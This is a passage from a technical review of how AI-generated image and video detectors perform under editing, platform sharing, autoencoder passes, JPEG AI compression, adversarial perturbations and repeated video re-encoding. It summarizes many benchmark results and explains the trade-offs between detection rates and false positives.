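An evader who applied the strongest tool against SIDA-13B once, at a randomly chosen setting, would therefore have succeeded on 5% to 25% of the images. For the average tool against FakeVLM, the range is roughly 0.6% to 3%.

The highest evasion rates in *WildFakeToolBench* come from a test that allowed many more attempts per image. Li and colleagues chose eight tools and tried all 255 combinations of them, with five joint settings for each, which gives up to 1,275 edited versions of each image. They counted an image as a success if at least one version got past the detector. The share of successful images, which they call coverage, exceeded 80% for every detector and reached 100% for three of them.

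A small chance per attempt is enough to produce such a result. If each of 1,275 versions had an independent chance of just 0.13%, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − (1 − 0.0013)¹²⁷⁵ ≈ 0.81.

Real versions of the same image are not independent, so 0.13% is not an estimate of the true rate. But it shows why coverage can exceed 80% even when the first try almost always fails. For FakeVLM, the best coverage rose from 46% with one tool (5 versions per image) to 63% with two (15 versions), 84% with three (35) and 92% with four (75).

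To turn coverage into evasion, someone would have to submit version after version and see the verdict each time. Li and colleagues assume the evader can see the detector's yes-or-no decision. This assumption is realistic for a public website that checks images on request, but less so for a platform that scores uploads silently or limits repeated submissions of near-identical images.

They also chose the eight tools by their performance on the same 105 images, which favours tools that happened to suit those images. They used only five of the six detectors to make the choice, so it can't have been fitted to the sixth, GPT-5.6 Luna. Coverage against that detector still exceeded 95%, although the images were the same.

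A similarity filter pulls the figures both ways. Li and colleagues discarded any edited version whose structural similarity (SSIM) to the original was below 0.75. SSIM compares two images x and y in small windows:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + a)(2σₓᵧ + b) / ((μₓ² + μᵧ² + a)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + b)).

Here μ is the average brightness in the window, σ² is its variance, σₓᵧ is the covariance between the two images, and a and b are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. The filter only roughly approximates Böhme and Kirchner's semantic constraint. A slight rotation misaligns the pixels and lowers the covariance, so the filter may reject an edit that a person would hardly notice. It may also accept an edit that looks plainly unnatural. Nobody asked people to judge the edited images, so some of the counted successes might not fool a human viewer.

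The filter also limits how many editing tools someone can combine. About four in five versions passed it after two tools, but only about two in five passed after all eight. Longer chains of tools did not reliably evade detectors better than short ones.

Like Succinct Labs, Li and colleagues edited only AI images. They also included no authentic photographs, so the study gives no false-positive rates. FakeVLM caught 101 of the 105 unedited images, but a program that labelled every picture AI-generated would have caught all 105, and none of the 156 tools would have changed its result.

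### Sharing on real platforms

Benchmarks of ordinary sharing do include authentic photographs. *TrueFake* (Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato, 2025) uploaded 20,000 authentic and 40,000 AI images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. The platforms changed the images only slightly (average SSIM 0.92 to 0.95), leaving them much closer to the originals than *WildFakeToolBench* required.

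Dell'Anna and colleagues trained six detectors on images that had not been shared. Their published rates give the following averages over eight generators and two collections of photographs:

| Detector | JPEG compression in training | AI images flagged: original | AI images flagged: after Facebook | Photographs flagged: original | Photographs flagged: after Facebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | Yes | 93% | 88% | 3% | 11% |
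| R50-ND | Yes | 79% | 81% | 0% | 8% |
| R50-E2P | Yes | 85% | 73% | 2% | 18% |
| P2G | No | 91% | 54% | 0% | 0% |
| MISLNet | Yes | 61% | 76% | 2% | 58% |
| NPR | No | 60% | 6% | 1% | 0% |

The NPR detector relies on relationships between neighbouring pixels that upsampling leaves behind, and Facebook's processing nearly erased those relationships. NPR caught 43% of the images from one older generator before they were uploaded, but only 8% after Facebook processed them. It still caught 43% after they went through the platform X, which leaves small images unchanged, so Facebook's processing must be responsible for the drop.

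CLIP-D held up best. It puts a simple classifier on top of CLIP, a large model trained to match pictures with captions, so it relies less on fine pixel patterns. It lost about 5 points on AI images shared on Facebook and about 1 point on those shared on X or Telegram. Unlike NPR, MISLNet caught more AI images after sharing, but mainly because it had become more likely to flag any image, and it wrongly flagged more than half of the authentic photographs.

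In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 17 detectors on images that had undergone harsher processing. They sent 10,000 authentic and 10,000 AI images between two and six times through eight messaging and social platforms. They also re-digitized the images by printing or displaying them and then scanning or photographing the result. Before the test, they fine-tuned 16 of the detectors on a small set of unprocessed images from the same collection.

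Fourteen detectors caught a smaller share of AI images after sending, and 16 did after re-digitization. A detector called SAFE dropped from 98% to 1% after sending. Three detectors that use a diffusion model to rebuild or analyse the image changed by less than a point after sending, but dropped sharply after re-digitization. DRCT-ConvB, which had the best overall accuracy, went from 94% to 93% after sending but fell to 64% after re-digitization, while DIRE and DNF fell from around 90% to about 1% or less. Resistance to one kind of damage is evidently a poor predictor of resistance to another. *SPECTRA-Net* (2026) describes a newer detector with a similar weakness. On the same benchmark, it caught 77% of the original AI images and 45% after re-digitization.

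AIDE was the most consistent, losing 4 points after sending and 3 after re-digitization. Its initial performance was mediocre, though, catching 79% of the original AI images and wrongly flagging 21% of authentic ones.

Detectors do worse in tests with simulated damage. Li, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?*, introduced AIGIBench, which includes 11 detectors and images from many generators. They degraded the images by applying fairly strong JPEG compression, adding noise, or shrinking and re-enlarging them. After compression, the detectors AIDE and SAFE classified almost every image as authentic. AIDE's detection rate fell from 67% to under 2%, and SAFE's fell from 63% to zero.

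A detector based on CLIP did better, but still fell from 72% to 33%. Part of this loss comes from its threshold. Its average precision, which measures how well the scores rank AI images above authentic ones, fell only from 76% to 72%. Guessing would give about 50%. The scores had mostly moved down together, so a lower threshold might recover many of the missed images. SAFE's average precision fell from 83% to 49%, so a new threshold would not help it tell AI images from authentic ones.

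AIDE's results differ between these two benchmarks partly because of its training. The supplement to *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* also reports results for AIDE without fine-tuning, which caught 56% of the original AI images but only 13% after they were sent through the platforms. Fine-tuning on just 2,500 images, none of which had been through the platforms, raised those figures to 79% and 75%. Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the benchmark's generators and photographs, but it shows that predicting how a detector will perform requires knowing what data it was trained on, as well as which detector it is.

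In *Beyond Artifacts*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2025) built RealChain with images from newer generators and imitated longer histories by applying random chains of uploads, downloads, filters, stickers, crops and screenshots. Six of the nine existing detectors caught fewer than 40% of the AI images even before this processing. One of them fell from 12% to 7% after it, but such a small loss isn't evidence of robustness when the detector caught so few images to begin with. The best existing detector, DDA, fell from 88% to 52%, while Liu and colleagues' own detector, REM, fell from 88% to 83%.

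### Training on processed images

The main reply to these findings is that developers can add compressed, blurred and noisy pictures to the training data, and REM's result supports it. Liu and colleagues trained REM to separate photographs from slightly altered copies made with an autoencoder. They also showed it degraded versions of the training images and penalised it when the degradation changed its internal description of an image in the wrong way. Without this second part of the training, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on authentic and AI images) fell by a further 16 points on processed images.

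Adding the same degraded images to the training of other models helped less. The better version of a detector built on DINOv3, the large vision model that REM also uses, had a balanced accuracy of 91% on clean images and 77% on processed ones. REM scored 91% and 84%. The processed training images therefore don't account for all of REM's advantage, and both detectors were still less accurate on processed images than on clean ones.

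The *TrueFake* results support the same conclusion. The two detectors trained without compressed images, NPR and P2G, lost the most detections, but MISLNet and R50-E2P also did badly even though their training included compression, blur and resizing. The detectors differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training images, but it does show that adding some compression to the training data is not enough.

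The evidence on processing that was absent from a detector's training is mixed. REM was trained on simulated compression and other damage, yet it reached a balanced accuracy of 97–98% on a separate set of pictures from Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, whose exact processing Liu and colleagues did not control. This is good evidence that the training carries over to ordinary platforms, but weaker evidence that it carries over to printed and rescanned pictures or to edits chosen to defeat the detector.

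People adapt quickly to some of the same damage. Li, Wang and colleagues asked 192 participants to judge original, shared and re-digitized images. For everyday scenes, participants caught 65% of the original AI images, 47% of the shared ones and 42% of the re-digitized ones. After studying a few more examples, they caught 66%, 66% and 63%, respectively. The improvement was smaller for newsworthy scenes, such as wars and disasters, where they still caught only 42% of the shared AI images. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the test itself.

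A detector that regains detections on processed images can also wrongly flag more authentic photographs. Processing raised REM's false-positive rate from 5% to 15%, and DDA's from 11% to 21%. In *TrueFake*, all four detectors trained with compression flagged more authentic pictures after the pictures had been shared on Facebook, while the two trained without it flagged none. Pandey had found a similar trade-off with blurred photographs.

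These rates matter when most pictures are authentic. If 10 of 1,000 processed images were AI-generated, REM would flag about 8 of them at its published rates, along with about 146 of the 990 photographs. A higher threshold would reduce false positives, but Liu and colleagues did not report how many AI images REM would then catch. The other sharing benchmarks don't report detection at a fixed low false-positive rate either, so we can't tell from them how much useful detection the training restores.

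Other changes to the training images can shift errors in the opposite direction. Li, Yan and colleagues tried rotation, colour changes and masking. Training one detector with colour changes cut its false-positive rate from 34% to 10%, but also cut its detection rate from 66% to 37%. They tested these versions on clean images and did not train on compressed ones, so the result suggests a trade-off but does not show whether training on compressed images helps.

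Good performance on shared images also does not establish that a detector can withstand deliberate evasion. AIDE lost no more than 5 points in Li, Wang and colleagues' tests of sending and re-digitization. In *WildFakeToolBench*, however, a single web-derived tool, with five settings to choose from, made AIDE miss all 85 images it had initially caught. The two groups used differently trained versions of AIDE, so their results are not directly comparable. None of these training experiments let an evader choose among several edited versions of an image to get past the retrained detector.

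## Images passed through an autoencoder or altered to fool a detector

Passing a photograph through an autoencoder adds a generator's trace, whereas blur and recompression mostly weaken one. The decoder leaves much the same trace whether the code it decodes comes from a generator or a photograph. The scene looks the same, but the picture loses most of its sensor noise and gains faint periodic patterns from upsampling. A detector that relies on the decoder's trace may then classify the photograph as AI-generated.

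Nebioglu and colleagues separated the decoder's effect from that of generated content. They studied inpainting, in which a generator repaints a chosen part of a picture but usually passes the whole picture through its autoencoder. The detector Corvi2023 flagged 91% of photographs that had only been passed through the autoencoder. Replacing all the generated content in inpainted pictures with real content changed the share of them it flagged by only about one percentage point.

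They also kept the generated part and restored the original pixels around it. Corvi2023's detection rate fell from 89% to 11%. DDA, the best existing detector in Liu and colleagues' tests, fell from 98% to 20%, and two commercial services fell from 83–86% to 10–12%. The generated content was the same in both versions, so the detectors must have relied mainly on the decoder's effect on the rest of the picture. This applies only to partial edits, since a fully generated image has no original pixels to restore.

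### Photographs reported as AI-generated

Misclassifying a real photograph as synthetic is most dangerous when the photograph shows a crime. Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) warn in *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content* that investigators and moderators could give a picture of real abuse less attention if they think it is synthetic. They trained a detector on authentic and generated faces, then tested it on about 1,000 authentic faces that they had passed through the autoencoders of four Stable Diffusion versions. It classified the great majority as synthetic, although its training had included no photographs processed this way.

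Their remedy uses two classifiers. The first separates untouched photographs from any image output by a generator's decoder. It flagged essentially all the laundered and generated images, along with 6% of untouched photographs. The second separates laundered photographs from fully generated images, with an AUC of 0.994. It correctly identified 95% of the laundered photographs and misclassified 3% of the generated images as laundered.

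After the images were shrunk to half size, the second classifier recognised only 62% of the laundered photographs. Its AUC was still 0.970, so most of the loss came from a badly placed threshold, which an operator could correct only if they knew about the resizing. The same four autoencoders also supplied both the training and test images. Pandey found that traces differ even between near-identical decoders, so the remedy may not work as well on an unfamiliar one.

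The autoencoder also greatly weakens the evidence of which camera took a picture, but doesn't erase it. A program that identified the correct camera model among 28 for 96% of photographs did so for only 39–57% after they passed through the autoencoder. A random guess would be right less than 4% of the time, so Mandelli and colleagues understate the remaining evidence when they liken the lower figures to random guessing.

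*Beyond Spectral Peaks* tests whether removing the spectral peaks left by upsampling stops detectors from wrongly flagging photographs passed through three newer autoencoders. With the peaks removed, simple detectors that measure only these peaks flagged 61–82% fewer of the photographs on average. Of seven trained detectors, only Corvi2023 showed a comparable drop, of 29–41%, and three flagged more photographs than before. Most of the trained detectors therefore appear to rely on something else, possibly the loss of sensor noise.

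*Simplicity Prevails* (2026) found that simple classifiers built on large vision models, including DINOv3, flagged few photographs that had only been through an autoencoder, at most 17% and usually under 10%. The paper treats the low rate as a critical limitation because it counts the autoencoder pass as a manipulation to catch, but it is an advantage for someone who wants to know whether the scene is real.

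How often a detector flags autoencoder copies depends largely on its training. Pandey found that classifiers trained on generated images flagged 15–25% of the copies. Classifiers trained on such copies flagged 50% when they used the vision model's final layer and 98% when they used its middle layers. Several developers, including Liu and colleagues, train detectors on autoencoder copies in place of generated images. This can improve detection of generated images, but it also trains the detector to flag the images a reversal produces.

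### JPEG AI

Ordinary compression may soon cause the same error unintentionally. JPEG AI, an international standard since February 2025, uses one neural network to compress a picture and another to rebuild it. The standard fixes the decoder's design, so pictures from different companies' products should carry similar traces.

Cannas, Mandelli and colleagues tested nine versions of detectors on authentic and AI-generated images in *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* (2024). At their strongest setting, JPEG AI stored a picture in 0.12 bits per pixel, one two-hundredth of the 24 bits an uncompressed colour pixel normally takes, and the results still scored well on standard measures of visual quality. The table gives the share of authentic photographs that five of the detectors flagged.

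| Detector | Original | JPEG AI, 0.12 bits per pixel | JPEG AI, 0.5 bits | JPEG AI, 1 bit | Ordinary JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 13% | 99% | 98% | 97% | 0% |
| Corvi2023 | 0% | 97% | 3% | 0% | 7% |
| Patch-based detector trained on faces | 16% | 96% | 61% | 32% | 15% |
| UnivFD, based on CLIP | 2% | 42% | 8% | 4% | 3% |
| Network trained with frequent blur and JPEG | 1% | 16% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

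All nine detectors falsely flagged more photographs at JPEG AI's strongest compression. With milder compression, the false alarms nearly disappeared for some detectors but not for others, so a single figure for JPEG AI's effect would be misleading.

JPEG AI and ordinary JPEG cause opposite errors in NPR, a detector that relies on the pixel relationships created by upsampling. JPEG AI's decoder also upsamples, and NPR flagged nearly every photograph compressed with it as AI-generated. Ordinary JPEG destroys those relationships, and NPR missed at least 95% of AI images at every quality tested. The supplement to *Is JPEG AI going to change image forensics?* reports that two other conventional formats, WebP and HEIC, also made NPR miss many more AI images without a similar rise in false alarms.

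Cannas and colleagues then retrained the patch-based detector with JPEG AI versions of a fifth of its images, which solved the problem only for mild compression. At 1 bit per pixel, the false-positive rate fell from 32% to 16%, about the same as on original photographs. At the strongest compression, it fell from 96% to 65%. The share of uncompressed AI images the detector missed rose from 15% to 19%. *Three Forensic Cues for JPEG AI Images* (2025) proposes recognising the codec itself, using a trace to tell JPEG AI pictures from AI-generated ones.

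### Detectors that rebuild the image

Some detectors use the autoencoder directly. They pass an image x through it and measure the reconstruction error,

Δ(x) = d(x, AE(x)),

where AE(x) is the rebuilt copy and d measures the visible difference between the two. A small error suggests that the image came from the generator that uses this autoencoder. AEROBLADE, one such detector, can try several autoencoders and keep the smallest error. It needs no training, and a developer can add a new generator by adding its autoencoder.

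But an image can be easy to rebuild for other reasons. A blurred photograph, for example, has little detail to lose. In Pandey's tests, AEROBLADE flagged 48% of slightly degraded photographs at a threshold meant to flag 5%. A later method, HFI, subtracts the reconstruction error of a blurred copy of the image to isolate the contribution of fine detail. The principle behind these methods does not distinguish a laundered photograph from a generated image, because both have been through the decoder.

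Blurring a photograph makes it look more authentic by Déjà VAE's score, which compares a vision model's descriptions instead of pixels. Pandey also trained two classifiers on 5,000 photographs, their autoencoder copies and blurred versions, without using any generated images. Déjà VAE-I uses only the image, and Déjà VAE-P compares the image with its copy. On the benchmark GenImage, at a 5% false-positive rate, Déjà VAE-I caught 87.5% of AI images, compared with 85.3% for SimLBR, a detector that uses more semantic features and was trained on 162,000 generated images.

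The classifiers no longer performed equally well once images were processed. After resizing with recompression, or after a mild blur, Pandey's classifiers lost 19–27 percentage points, while SimLBR lost at most 8. Déjà VAE-I lost about 10 points from recompression alone. Déjà VAE-P lost 3 when Pandey shrank the images slightly, but about 25 when he enlarged them. For the resizing and recompression tests, Pandey reset each threshold using photographs processed in the same way, so a misplaced threshold does not explain the losses in those tests.

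The gap was larger on Chameleon, a collection of images from the web. SimLBR caught 84% of the AI images, Déjà VAE-P 49% and Déjà VAE-I 34%. Processing explains part of the gap, since Déjà VAE-P caught 75% of the images whose dimensions suggested untouched generator output but only 42% of those that had almost certainly been resized. The choice of layers also mattered. A version of Déjà VAE-I that used the vision model's final layer caught 61% rather than 34%.

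Pandey added resized and recompressed images to the training data. Detection of enlarged images rose from 73% to 85%, but false alarms on resized photographs roughly doubled. The detection rate stayed at about 48% on Chameleon, a set of web images whose processing nobody had controlled.

The autoencoder trace still helped as a second source of evidence. Adding Déjà VAE-P's score to SimLBR's raised detection on Chameleon from 84% to 87% and reduced the share of degraded photographs wrongly flagged from 8% to 4%.

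### Changes computed to fool a detector

An adversarial perturbation can be much harder to see than blur because the evader chooses each pixel's change for its effect on the detector's score. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of a million pixel values, and each weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001. Random noise that moves every value up or down by one level typically changes the score by about √1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1, because most of the effects cancel. If the evader instead moves every value one level in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. Real detectors are more complicated, but many behave roughly like such a sum for very small changes.

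The evader looks for an image x′ that maximises the error L(f(x′), y) of the detector f, where y is the correct label. The constraint ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε limits how far x′ may differ from the original image x.

Carlini and Farid showed in 2020 that altered images could fool a detector the attacker had no access to. They computed the changes on a substitute classifier and reduced the target detector's AUC from 0.95 to 0.22, so it usually rated AI images as less suspicious than photographs. Their tests used older image generators.

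Mavali, Ricker and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of AI-Generated Image Detectors in the Real World*, tested four newer detectors, two of them built on CLIP. The evader could not inspect the target, but in most of the attacks could compute perturbations on the other detectors. Mavali and colleagues then imitated the damage that images suffer on social media. These are average AUCs for one generator's images and a set of photographs:

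| Attack | No later processing | Moderate processing | Heavy processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Computed on one other detector | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Computed on three other detectors | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Computed on three, with allowance for resizing | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.48 |
| One perturbation reused on many images | 0.47 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Based on up to 500 queries to the target | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

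Moderate processing did little to protect the detectors from the strongest attack. Heavy processing disrupted the attack more, but also made detection much worse when there was no attack. The lowest figures probably overstate what an ordinary evader can achieve, because Mavali and colleagues altered photographs as well as AI images. Pushing the two groups' scores in opposite directions lowers AUC more than changing the AI images alone.

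They also tested Hive, a commercial detector, on a small sample of about 100 authentic and 100 AI images. Its accuracy fell from 96% to 84% on AI images and from 99% to 52% on authentic ones. In this test, it was easier to make the detector misclassify authentic images than AI images. Hive confirmed the findings.

To defend UnivFD, Mavali and colleagues replaced its vision model with versions trained to give nearly the same output when an image is slightly altered. Under the strongest attack, the average AUC rose from almost zero to 0.69 or 0.76, depending on the version. Without an attack, it fell from 0.91 to 0.88 or 0.84. The attack relied on substitute detectors, so an evader with access to the strengthened model might do better.

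### Attacks on reconstruction

Reconstruction-based detectors can be attacked even though they have no trained classifier. Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested AEROBLADE, HFI and a newer detector called RDD in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. They changed AI images so that an autoencoder would rebuild them less accurately. The evader had to know the general detection method, but not which of the three detectors or which autoencoders the operator used.

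Changes of at most three or four brightness levels out of 255 lowered the AUC to 0.5 or below when the attack and the detector used the same autoencoder. Attacks computed with one autoencoder also worked against detectors that used others, though usually less well. The same altered images worked against all three detectors. The more effective of the two attacks also altered the images more visibly, according to a measure of perceived difference.

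Light JPEG compression or blur slightly improved detection of the altered images by disrupting the changes. Stronger processing outweighed this benefit by damaging the evidence the detector uses. Demchenko and colleagues offered no general defence, although a second component of RDD, which tests how well the generator's diffusion model can process the image's code, became more accurate as the changes grew. This component helped considerably against one attack and much less against the other, in a test on only 100 AI images. The full experiments used 300 AI images and 100 photographs, so the exact figures are less certain than the overall weakness.

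### Expert attacks and ordinary software

Computing a perturbation takes some skill with neural networks and access to a suitable substitute detector. Using one can take much less skill, because an expert could distribute a single perturbation for others to add to their pictures. In Mavali and colleagues' tests, such a perturbation lowered the average AUC to 0.47, although moderate processing reduced its effect.

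Passing an image through an autoencoder requires even less knowledge, because the evader does not need a detector to test against and public generators already contain the necessary autoencoders. Widely used editing programs offer an option to restore the original background after inpainting. Nebioglu and colleagues' lowest detection rates are therefore for pictures that people may produce without trying to evade detection.

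Phone cameras raise a similar problem for authentic pictures. *Deepfakes* (2025) notes that modern phones combine several exposures into a photograph and enhance it, and reports that most detectors were markedly less accurate on raw iPhone images. Some phones now use neural networks for steps such as sharpening and low-light enhancement. According to *Addressing Image Authenticity When Cameras Use Generative AI* (2026), many of these networks share training objectives with generative editing models and can invent detail in the same way.

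*LAION-Mobile* (2026) tests detectors on a million smartphone photographs. At a threshold of 0.5, false-positive rates ranged from 0% for detectors biased towards calling images authentic to 98% for DIRE, which rebuilds the image with a diffusion model. The false alarms depended on the phone's processing and the detector's training data; brightness, camera sensitivity and time of day did not explain them. The phones with the heaviest neural processing in the collection dated from 2018 to 2020, so false-positive rates may be higher on current phones.

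## AI-generated video after repeated reposting

A video codec compresses frames much as JPEG compresses photographs, but it also copies material from one frame to another, which can lose more fine detail. People repost videos across several platforms, and each platform usually compresses the file again. In some experiments, AI-video detectors lose almost no accuracy after this compression, while in others they end up no better than guessing. The experiments differ in how many times the researchers compressed the videos, which generators they used and how they measured success.

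### How a video codec discards detail

Codecs such as H.264 divide each frame into blocks. The encoder predicts each block B from pixels it has already coded, either nearby in the same frame or in another frame, shifted to follow any movement. It subtracts this prediction P, and a block transform T turns the remaining difference into coefficients for different frequencies. The encoder then rounds the coefficients with a step size q, as in JPEG, and the viewer sees

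B̂ = P + T⁻¹(q · round(T(B − P)/q)).

Compression makes authentic and generated videos more alike because it can erase both a camera's sensor noise and a generator's faint irregularities. For example, a patch of sky may flicker so faintly that no coefficient of the difference between two frames exceeds 3. A quantization step size of 10 then rounds every coefficient to zero, and the decoder repeats the patch from the earlier frame.

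A second pass with the same blocks, predictions and step sizes would change little, because each coefficient would already be a multiple of its step size. But another platform will seldom use the same settings. It may resize the video, which moves the edges of the blocks, and it chooses its own step sizes. A coefficient of 6 becomes 5 with a step size of 5, and 11 with a step size of 11, so some of the detail survives either pass alone. If the pass with the smaller step size comes first and the other follows, the 6 becomes 5 and then 0. A second rounding can also make a coefficient larger, but it can't restore the original value, and encoders tend to favour zeros because they take up the least space. The first few passes should do most of the damage, since little fine detail will be left for later ones to remove.

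### Eighteen detectors after simulated reposting

*Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan et al., 2026) tested 18 detectors on 10,000 videos put through simulated reposting. About 70% of the videos were AI-generated or AI-edited. Three recent generators animated the first frame of a real video, while other tools replaced a person, changed the lighting or continued the clip. About half of the source footage came from a search for videos of crime, disasters, surveillance and war, where a fake could do the most harm.

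The researchers measured how six platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and WhatsApp, compress uploads. To imitate reposting, they then put every video, authentic or not, through a mixed chain of 1, 5, 10 or 20 re-encodings. Four in ten videos were re-encoded only once, so the results reflect light as well as heavy reposting.

No detector caught more than 15% of the fakes at a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows six of them.

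| Detector | AUC | Fakes caught at 1% FPR | Fakes flagged at default threshold | Authentic videos flagged at default threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | 0.638 | 14.1% | 11.9% | 0.5% |
| Skyra-RL | 0.600 | 11.4% | 27.5% | 2.5% |
| Ivy-xDetector | 0.649 | 3.0% | 13.8% | 5.4% |
| GenD | 0.570 | 1.6% | 1.6% | 1.0% |
| D3 | 0.693 | 1.3% | 73.9% | 43.9% |
| FIRE | 0.545 | 1.2% | 100% | 100% |

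*Seeing What Matters* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2025) introduces WaveRep, which is trained to recognise low-level traces of generation instead of visible mistakes. Skyra-RL and Ivy-xDetector are vision-language models that explain their verdicts in words. D3 needs no training and measures a kind of acceleration, x_t − 2x_{t−1} + x_{t−2}, where x_t describes the frame at time t. The result is zero when the picture changes at a steady rate.

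D3 had the highest AUC, but at a 1% false-positive rate it was barely better than flagging videos at random. At that rate, WaveRep caught about ten times as many fakes as D3.

Errors also varied with the kind of footage. D3's false-positive rate was 39 percentage points higher on authentic videos with camera effects, such as a lens hunting for focus or fast objects skewed by the sensor, than on other authentic videos. This is presumably because the effects disturb the frame-to-frame changes D3 measures. The vision-language models detected fakes of violent and chaotic scenes less often than other fakes, with rates about 14 percentage points lower for Ivy-xDetector and about 13 lower for Skyra-RL.

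### Separating compression from unfamiliar videos

A low score on these videos could mean that compression had erased the evidence or that the detector had never worked on such material. To distinguish between these explanations, Liu, Luan and colleagues tested four of the detectors on an older benchmark, on their own videos before the simulated reposting, and on the same videos after 5 to 30 re-encodings.

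Skyra-RL's AUC fell from 0.74 on the older benchmark to 0.63 on the new videos, before any reposting. Re-encoding lowered it by only another 0.06. WaveRep, by contrast, scored 0.98 on the older benchmark and 0.93 on the new videos, but dropped to about 0.5 within five re-encodings. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout.

Since the videos were otherwise identical, re-encoding must have caused WaveRep's collapse. The cause of Skyra-RL's earlier loss is less certain because the new videos differ from the older benchmark in their generators, subject matter and share of partial edits, and the experiment did not vary these separately.

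The pictures fit this account of WaveRep's failure. In a frame from one generator, Liu, Luan and colleagues found faint edges scattered across smooth areas such as sky and smoke. After 20 re-encodings, these edges had disappeared, leaving the outline of the main object and the codec's block pattern. The real frame looked much the same. In another generated frame, most of the high-frequency content had disappeared after ten re-encodings.

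Beyond five re-encodings, none of the four detectors lost much more. The experiment has no separate result for a single pass, but the full benchmark gives a hint. WaveRep's AUC there was 0.64, although it scored only about 0.52 on videos re-encoded five times or more. If those videos make up 60% of the benchmark and the scores of authentic videos don't depend on the length of the chain, its AUC on the remaining 40% would have to be

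(0.64 − 0.6 × 0.52) / 0.4 ≈ 0.82.

This is only a rough estimate, but it suggests that one pass leaves WaveRep a good deal of evidence.

The older benchmark supports the same conclusion. Ma, Xue and colleagues (2026) converted all its videos to H.264 in *Your One-Stop Solution for AI-Generated Video Detection* so that the file format would not reveal which were fake. WaveRep therefore scored 0.98 on video that had already been re-encoded, although the conversion may have degraded it less than a platform's would.

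### Crisis footage and a news badge

*Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents RA-Bench, a benchmark built from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine generators used the first frame of each clip and a description of what happened to produce 16,056 matching fakes. Someone could misuse a genuine news photograph in the same way to fabricate footage of what happened next.

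Many detectors failed on RA-Bench clips before any simulated sharing. Seven conventional detectors had scored AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier public collections. On RA-Bench, their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57, depending on the generator.

To simulate sharing, Liang and colleagues took 150 of the real clips and their 1,350 matching fakes. In the full condition, they shrank each video, lowered its frame rate, added a small made-up news badge in a corner, and re-encoded it with two codecs in turn. They also tested the two re-encodings alone and with each of the other changes.

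Vision-language models fine-tuned to detect AI video had the largest losses. The table gives averages over five configurations, because two of the three models were tested with two ways of labelling the frames. The false-positive rates follow from the published detection rates and balanced accuracies.

| Processing | Fakes flagged | Authentic clips flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the benchmark's standard encoding | 46% | 27% |
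| Two re-encodings | 30% | 21% |
| Two re-encodings and a lower frame rate | 20% | 23% |
| Two re-encodings and a news badge | 14% | 11% |
| Two re-encodings and shrinking | 8% | 15% |
| Full condition | 1.4% | 7% |

Compression alone accounted for only about 16 points of the fall from 46.0% to 1.4%. The badge further cut detection by more than half, though it left the rest of the scene unchanged. It also reduced false alarms, so the models apparently became more likely to classify anything that looked like news as real.

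Part of the loss is related to timing. On unprocessed clips, the two Skyra models had a balanced accuracy of about 68% when their instructions included a timestamp for each frame, but only 56% with plain frame numbers instead. Much of their apparent skill therefore came from the timestamps rather than the pictures. Lowering the frame rate reduced balanced accuracy by about 12 points for the versions with timestamps and about 3 points for those with frame numbers.

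In the full condition, the models flagged authentic clips more often than fakes. The published verdicts don't show whether a different threshold would help.

The full condition lowered the average AUC of the seven conventional detectors only from 0.51 to 0.47, but they were already close to guessing. At a 5% false-positive rate, they caught 5.7% of the fakes before processing and 2.8% after. ForgeLens's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.36, while DeCoF's rose slightly, from 0.60 to 0.62.

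### Detectors that survive one re-encoding

Other researchers report much better results after a single pass. In *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) rebuild a video with an autoencoder and classify the differences between the original and rebuilt frames. They train the autoencoder together with the classifier, so it learns to produce differences that help separate fake from authentic videos. The classifier looks at several successive frames at once and can learn patterns over time as well as within a frame.

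Researchers re-encoded authentic and generated videos with H.264 at three compression strengths. On videos from four generators, the detector's average AUC stayed at about 0.97 at all three. On a harder set from more recent generators, the AUC fell from 0.94 but remained above 0.92 at the strongest setting. The detector was not trained on these collections.

One compression pass can still greatly reduce the accuracy of a detector that relies on finer detail. The detector in *Revealing Artifacts via Noise Amplification* (Cheng, Gui and Wang, 2026) keeps only the last three of the eight binary digits that record each pixel's brightness. These digits can change completely when the brightness hardly changes. For example, they are 111 for a brightness of 183 and 000 for 184. After one strong H.264 pass, the detector's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%. On authentic videos alone it fell from 91% to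 63%, so the detector wrongly flagged about four times as many of them.

A detector can remain fairly accurate after a video has been re-encoded repeatedly. *Exposing and Mitigating Temporal Attack in Deepfake Video Detection* (2026) presents SpInShield, a detector of manipulated faces, and reports an average AUC of 0.88 after a chain of resizing, noise removal, frame-rate changes and repeated re-encoding, compared with 0.79 for the best competing detector. This result may not carry over to entirely generated scenes, because a detector of face manipulation can concentrate on one familiar kind of object.

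These findings are compatible with WaveRep's collapse. Jiang and colleagues compressed each video once, whereas WaveRep did no better than guessing after five passes and probably did much better after one. Nobody has published results for Jiang and colleagues' detector after more passes, so it might hold up better than WaveRep or fail in the same way.

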